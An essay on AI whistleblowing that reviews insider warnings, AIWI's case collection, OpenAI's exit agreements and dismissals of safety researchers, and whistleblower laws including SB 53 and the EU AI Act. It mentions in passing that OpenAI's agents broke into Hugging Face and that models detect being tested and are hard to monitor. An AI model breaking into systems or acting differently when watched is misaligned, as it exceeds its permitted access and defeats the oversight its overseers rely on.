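Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats repeated this account, which came from The New York Times, in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October 2026. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter in August without mentioning the warnings.

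If the account is right, the two employees told their own managers, as engineers at Boeing and GM had done. Taking the warning outside the company would have been riskier because of the agreements AI employees sign, how their employers treat leaks, and which reports the law protects.

### Twenty-two cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, which helps insiders find advice and lawyers, searched for whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. By March 2026 it had published 22 that concerned AI safety or the frontier developers. In six of them the insider is named:

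| Insider | Company | Concern | Told first | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson | Google, 2018 | A censored search engine for China | Company | Google ended the project |
| Timnit Gebru | Google, 2020 | Suppression of research on language models' risks | Company | Google reorganised its AI ethics work |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla, from 2021 | Safety precautions and driver-assistance software | Company | Recall of 2 million vehicles |
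| Frances Haugen | Facebook, 2021 | Harm to users | Outsiders | Official scrutiny and new laws |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft, 2024 | Violent and sexualised images from an image generator | Company | New safety features |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and others | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2024 | AI risks and limits on speaking about them | Outsiders | OpenAI changed its exit agreements |

AIWI's newsletter announcing the collection is more optimistic than the cases justify. AIWI writes that the six whistleblowers tried internal channels first, but its case pages list only outside channels for Haugen and Kokotajlo. It also writes that every case changed something at the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as a change. Complaints that had no effect would probably never have become known, so a perfect record among famous cases is weak evidence that complaints usually work.

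The claims about legislation are also weakly supported. AIWI credits Haugen's testimony with directly shaping the EU's Digital Services Act, but the European Commission proposed that law in December 2020, nine months before her documents appeared in the press. Her testimony could have influenced only the later negotiations. The newsletter also says that Kokotajlo's case influenced California's SB 53, but later says the direct link is unknown.

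In the other 16 cases, people spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six cases concern OpenAI and five concern Elon Musk's xAI. Some have little to do with safety, such as a complaint that a data-centre project had signed no deals. AIWI worked from public sources and invited the whistleblowers to review their case studies, but did not ask the companies for their side.

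David Graham's testimony on Vioxx mixed four kinds of evidence, and AI insiders have offered all four:

| Kind of evidence | Example | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic record | A 200-page Meta document that let chatbots have romantic conversations with minors | Meta, which confirmed that the document was genuine |
| Testimony about an event | More than 30 current and former xAI workers said its chatbot had produced child sexual abuse material on request | The workers' accounts against each other; xAI's logs |
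| Inference from data | OpenAI's shorter safety tests would miss dangers, because testers had once found some only after two months | A longer test of the same model |
| Judgement about the future | Loss of control over AI could lead to human extinction | Later events; until then, only the reasoning |

The Meta document had the clearest effect. After Reuters published its contents, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. xAI reportedly filed no reports in 2024 with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which can confirm that number from its own files without relying on the workers.

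### Agreements never to criticise OpenAI

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, even by repeating public facts. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The researcher Kokotajlo refused, although his equity was worth about $2 million and made up 85% of his family's wealth. After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms.

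In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted in full. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
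- support a culture of open criticism
- not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter did not describe a single test result or incident. The signatories said this was because confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". That is plausible, but readers could not tell whether the signatories knew something alarming or were worried in general. The most solid revelation of 2024 was the text of OpenAI's exit agreement, which showed how the company treated its staff but revealed nothing about its models.

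OpenAI has since published a policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Companies can rewrite such policies, however, and they usually judge their own compliance.

Leaking anonymously has become harder. In February 2026, insiders reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to employees' messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles based on leaks, and it searched for matching internal material to work out which employees had seen the information. OpenAI has a legitimate use for such a tool, since a leaker might pass its technical secrets to a competitor.

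But the tool is more likely to identify employees who disclose specific details. If an article quotes a test result from a document that 15 people have opened, investigators start with 15 names, whereas they start with thousands if the article reports only that an employee thinks the company is moving too fast. Employees who want to stay anonymous therefore have a reason to leave out the details that would let an outsider check their claims.

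### Jacob Coxon's warning

Coxon put his name to his warning, but it still included few details that others could check. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

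In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) describes Coxon's argument that safety work at both companies could not withstand the pressure to compete. Coxon did not accuse either company of faking that work. He argued that researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make this decision alone.

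Coxon's resignation revealed almost no new facts. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was concerned about what the race would force it to do later. He called models' awareness of being tested "just a daily fact", which developers had already described in their own reports. In ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), he estimated that the big risks came up in conversation a couple of times a week, wherever one worked in the company. This was new testimony about the mood among staff, but it tells outsiders little about the models.

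He had been at Anthropic for only four months and, according to Stanciuc, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. ABC News called him a safety researcher. The difference matters because someone who trains models may know a lot about their abilities without having seen the safety test results.

Coxon's finances give little reason to doubt his sincerity. He left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still held OpenAI equity, which could in theory gain value from Anthropic's embarrassment, but he attacked OpenAI in the same post.

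Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a more informative reply. Hubinger agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The estimate is a personal judgement that no experiment can confirm, but the lack of a plan is closer to a fact. Hubinger was in a position to know it, and it was awkward for a current employee to admit.

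Within days of the resignation, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said that AI development should slow down. The timing suggests that the resignation had some influence, though worries about the summer's break-ins were already widespread. On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" on the current path (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said at the same hearing that they were focused on safety.

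### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI accused three safety researchers it had fired of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It said it had reached this conclusion after a thorough investigation, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

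The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking concerns about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's Astra model, which had appeared in The Information in September. They also denied any improper contact with METR, and warned that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but would not disclose the specific reasons. The only detailed reasons come from what the three say the company told them:

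- **Korbak** said OpenAI objected to the way he had communicated with METR, and told him so only verbally. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.
- **Wang** said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it, but they had not done so.
- **Balesni** said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

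Wang also said that she had opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a Fortune commentary that Koch (2026) wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. All three are advocates in this dispute and describe themselves as people who help AI whistleblowers speak out. Koch is also a founder of AIWI, so AIWI's collection of cases and this criticism of OpenAI are not independent of each other. The commentary's sharpest point is that OpenAI signed the White House accord, which committed it to work with an outside auditor, two days before news broke that it had fired METR's main contact.

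Reports later in October gave OpenAI's account a little more support. The company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. A leaker might use that setting, but so might anyone who values privacy. The researchers maintain that they never shared confidential information outside the company. If the messages are gone, neither side can use them as evidence, whereas Mark Forkner's messages at Boeing survived for a jury to read. METR should still have its copy of any correspondence with Korbak, which could show what he sent.

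The public doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the three researchers mishandled, who received it or which written rule they are accused of breaking. The 20 House Democrats asked about most of this and gave the company until 13 November to answer. It would also help to know how OpenAI treats employees who break the same rules for reasons unrelated to safety. The two accounts may not conflict, because the researchers could have broken a rule that the company doesn't normally enforce.

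They also wrote in their letter that they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict outside evaluators. OpenAI gave METR and three other organisations new access in November, so the worst of this has not happened, although each agreement is narrow.

OpenAI has faced similar accusations before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it fired in 2024, said he had written a memo criticising the company's security, and that the leak it accused him of was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. Mowshowitz summarises this account in *OpenAI #8* and warns that it is only one side of the story. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), the company dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI cited sexual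 discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A large company will sometimes dismiss people who happen to have raised concerns, so a few such cases don't prove a policy of retaliation. But an employee deciding whether to speak has to judge the risk without knowing whether these dismissals were retaliation.

### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose that a safety tester in San Francisco finds that her company's new model, with a little coaxing, gives very effective help with making a biological weapon. Her managers plan to release it anyway, and as far as she knows this is legal. Four sets of rules might protect her if she reports it:

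| Rule | Status | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | In force | Employees | Suspected violations of any law or regulation | Government agencies; managers, or colleagues who can investigate |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | The state attorney general; federal authorities; managers, or covered colleagues who can investigate |
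| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a proposal in August 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Federal regulators and law enforcement; Congress; managers, or colleagues who can investigate |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, trainees and former staff | Breaches of the Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | The company; national or EU authorities; the public in some cases |

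Section 1102.5 probably doesn't protect her. It covers employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation, even if they turn out to be wrong, but she doesn't think there is a violation. LawAI considers this the most important gap in the existing protection.

SB 53 fills much of this gap. A biological weapon could easily meet the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, and assessing such risks is her job. Section 1102.5 may protect her too. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so if her company's framework promises not to release such a model, releasing it could break the law.

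If the model helped people make conventional explosives instead, SB 53 would probably not protect her, however many people might die. The law's definition covers only certain ways a model could cause disaster, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. If a colleague who trains models heard about the result over lunch and reported it, SB 53 might not protect him, because handling such risks is not his job. LawAI had praised an earlier version of the bill for including contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final law left them out.

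If the company fired her, she would have to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for a legitimate reason. This rule is designed for disputes like the one at OpenAI, where each side gives a different explanation. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a danger through it, and normally inform directors every quarter. Under this system, a warning like the one about monitoring at OpenAI should at least reach the board.

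SB 53 may not have protected Korbak and Balesni. The law does not list METR or Redwood as recipients, so conversations with them might not count as protected reports, even if everything in the researchers' letter is true. Coxon's posts on X would not count either.

The federal **AI Whistleblower Protection Act** would be much broader. Senator Charles Grassley, who had investigated Merck and the FDA over Vioxx, introduced it in May 2025. Under the bill, the tester could report both the explosives and the biological weapon, and could take her evidence to Congress. Her colleague could report them too, whatever his job. Companies could not use employment contracts to make staff give up these rights. The idea is not especially radical, since the bill's wording about a "substantial and specific danger" resembles that of an Illinois law that already protects employees in every industry.

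**EU law** protects people who report breaches of the law, and the AI Act broadens what counts as a breach. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing the tester's model without adequate safeguards might well be illegal in Europe. The EU's AI Office has an online tool that lets insiders contact it anonymously. The tester could use it from San Francisco, but she could not rely on European law to get her job back if she were fired in California.

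An existing law may also cover only part of the problem an employee wants to report. Haugen relied on investor-protection law, and lawyers for OpenAI employees complained to the SEC in 2024 about the company's confidentiality agreements. As Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to sell shares to the public, misleading statements about safety may become easier to report to the SEC. The SEC could then punish a company for hiding a danger from investors, but it has no power to decide whether the model is safe to release.

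### Trade secrets, security and false alarms

Companies have good reasons for not wanting employees to decide which secrets to reveal. If the law protected any disclosure about a frontier model, a competitor could hire one of its developers and obtain the company's methods under the pretext of whistleblowing. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A tester who thinks her company is acting legally can't safely rely on this protection.

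LawAI suggests protecting reports of serious but legal dangers if they go to a designated government office. This answers most of the objection, since the office is not a competitor and can keep the reports confidential. It also reduces the security risk, because prompts that got a model to help with a biological weapon would be much less dangerous in a secure government system than published in a newspaper. The office would still become an attractive target for spies, so it would need protection similar to the developers' own.

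The disadvantage of letting AI employees report only to officials is that the public would depend on those officials to act. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had a report explaining GM's airbag failures seven years before the recall, and the FAA did not publish its forecast of further 737 MAX crashes. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, someone who has reported a breach to the authorities can go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, and can do so immediately if the public is in imminent danger. The "Right to Warn" letter asked for something similar. For AI, it would make sense to let employees disclose that a danger exists but not how to exploit it.

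Unfounded reports are the harder problem. Employees who fear the end of humanity may sincerely report ambiguous results. The "reasonable cause to believe" standard protects people who make honest mistakes, because otherwise employees would have to be certain before coming forward. None of the four sets of rules offers a reward, so employees have little to gain from inventing a danger, though someone who expects to be dismissed might file a report in the hope of protection.

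A mistaken report does less harm when someone can check it quickly. If the tester hands over her prompts and the model is on sale, an official could repeat her test in an afternoon, with help from an expert who can tell whether the answers would work. If the model has not been released, the official would need the company's permission or a legal power to run the same test.
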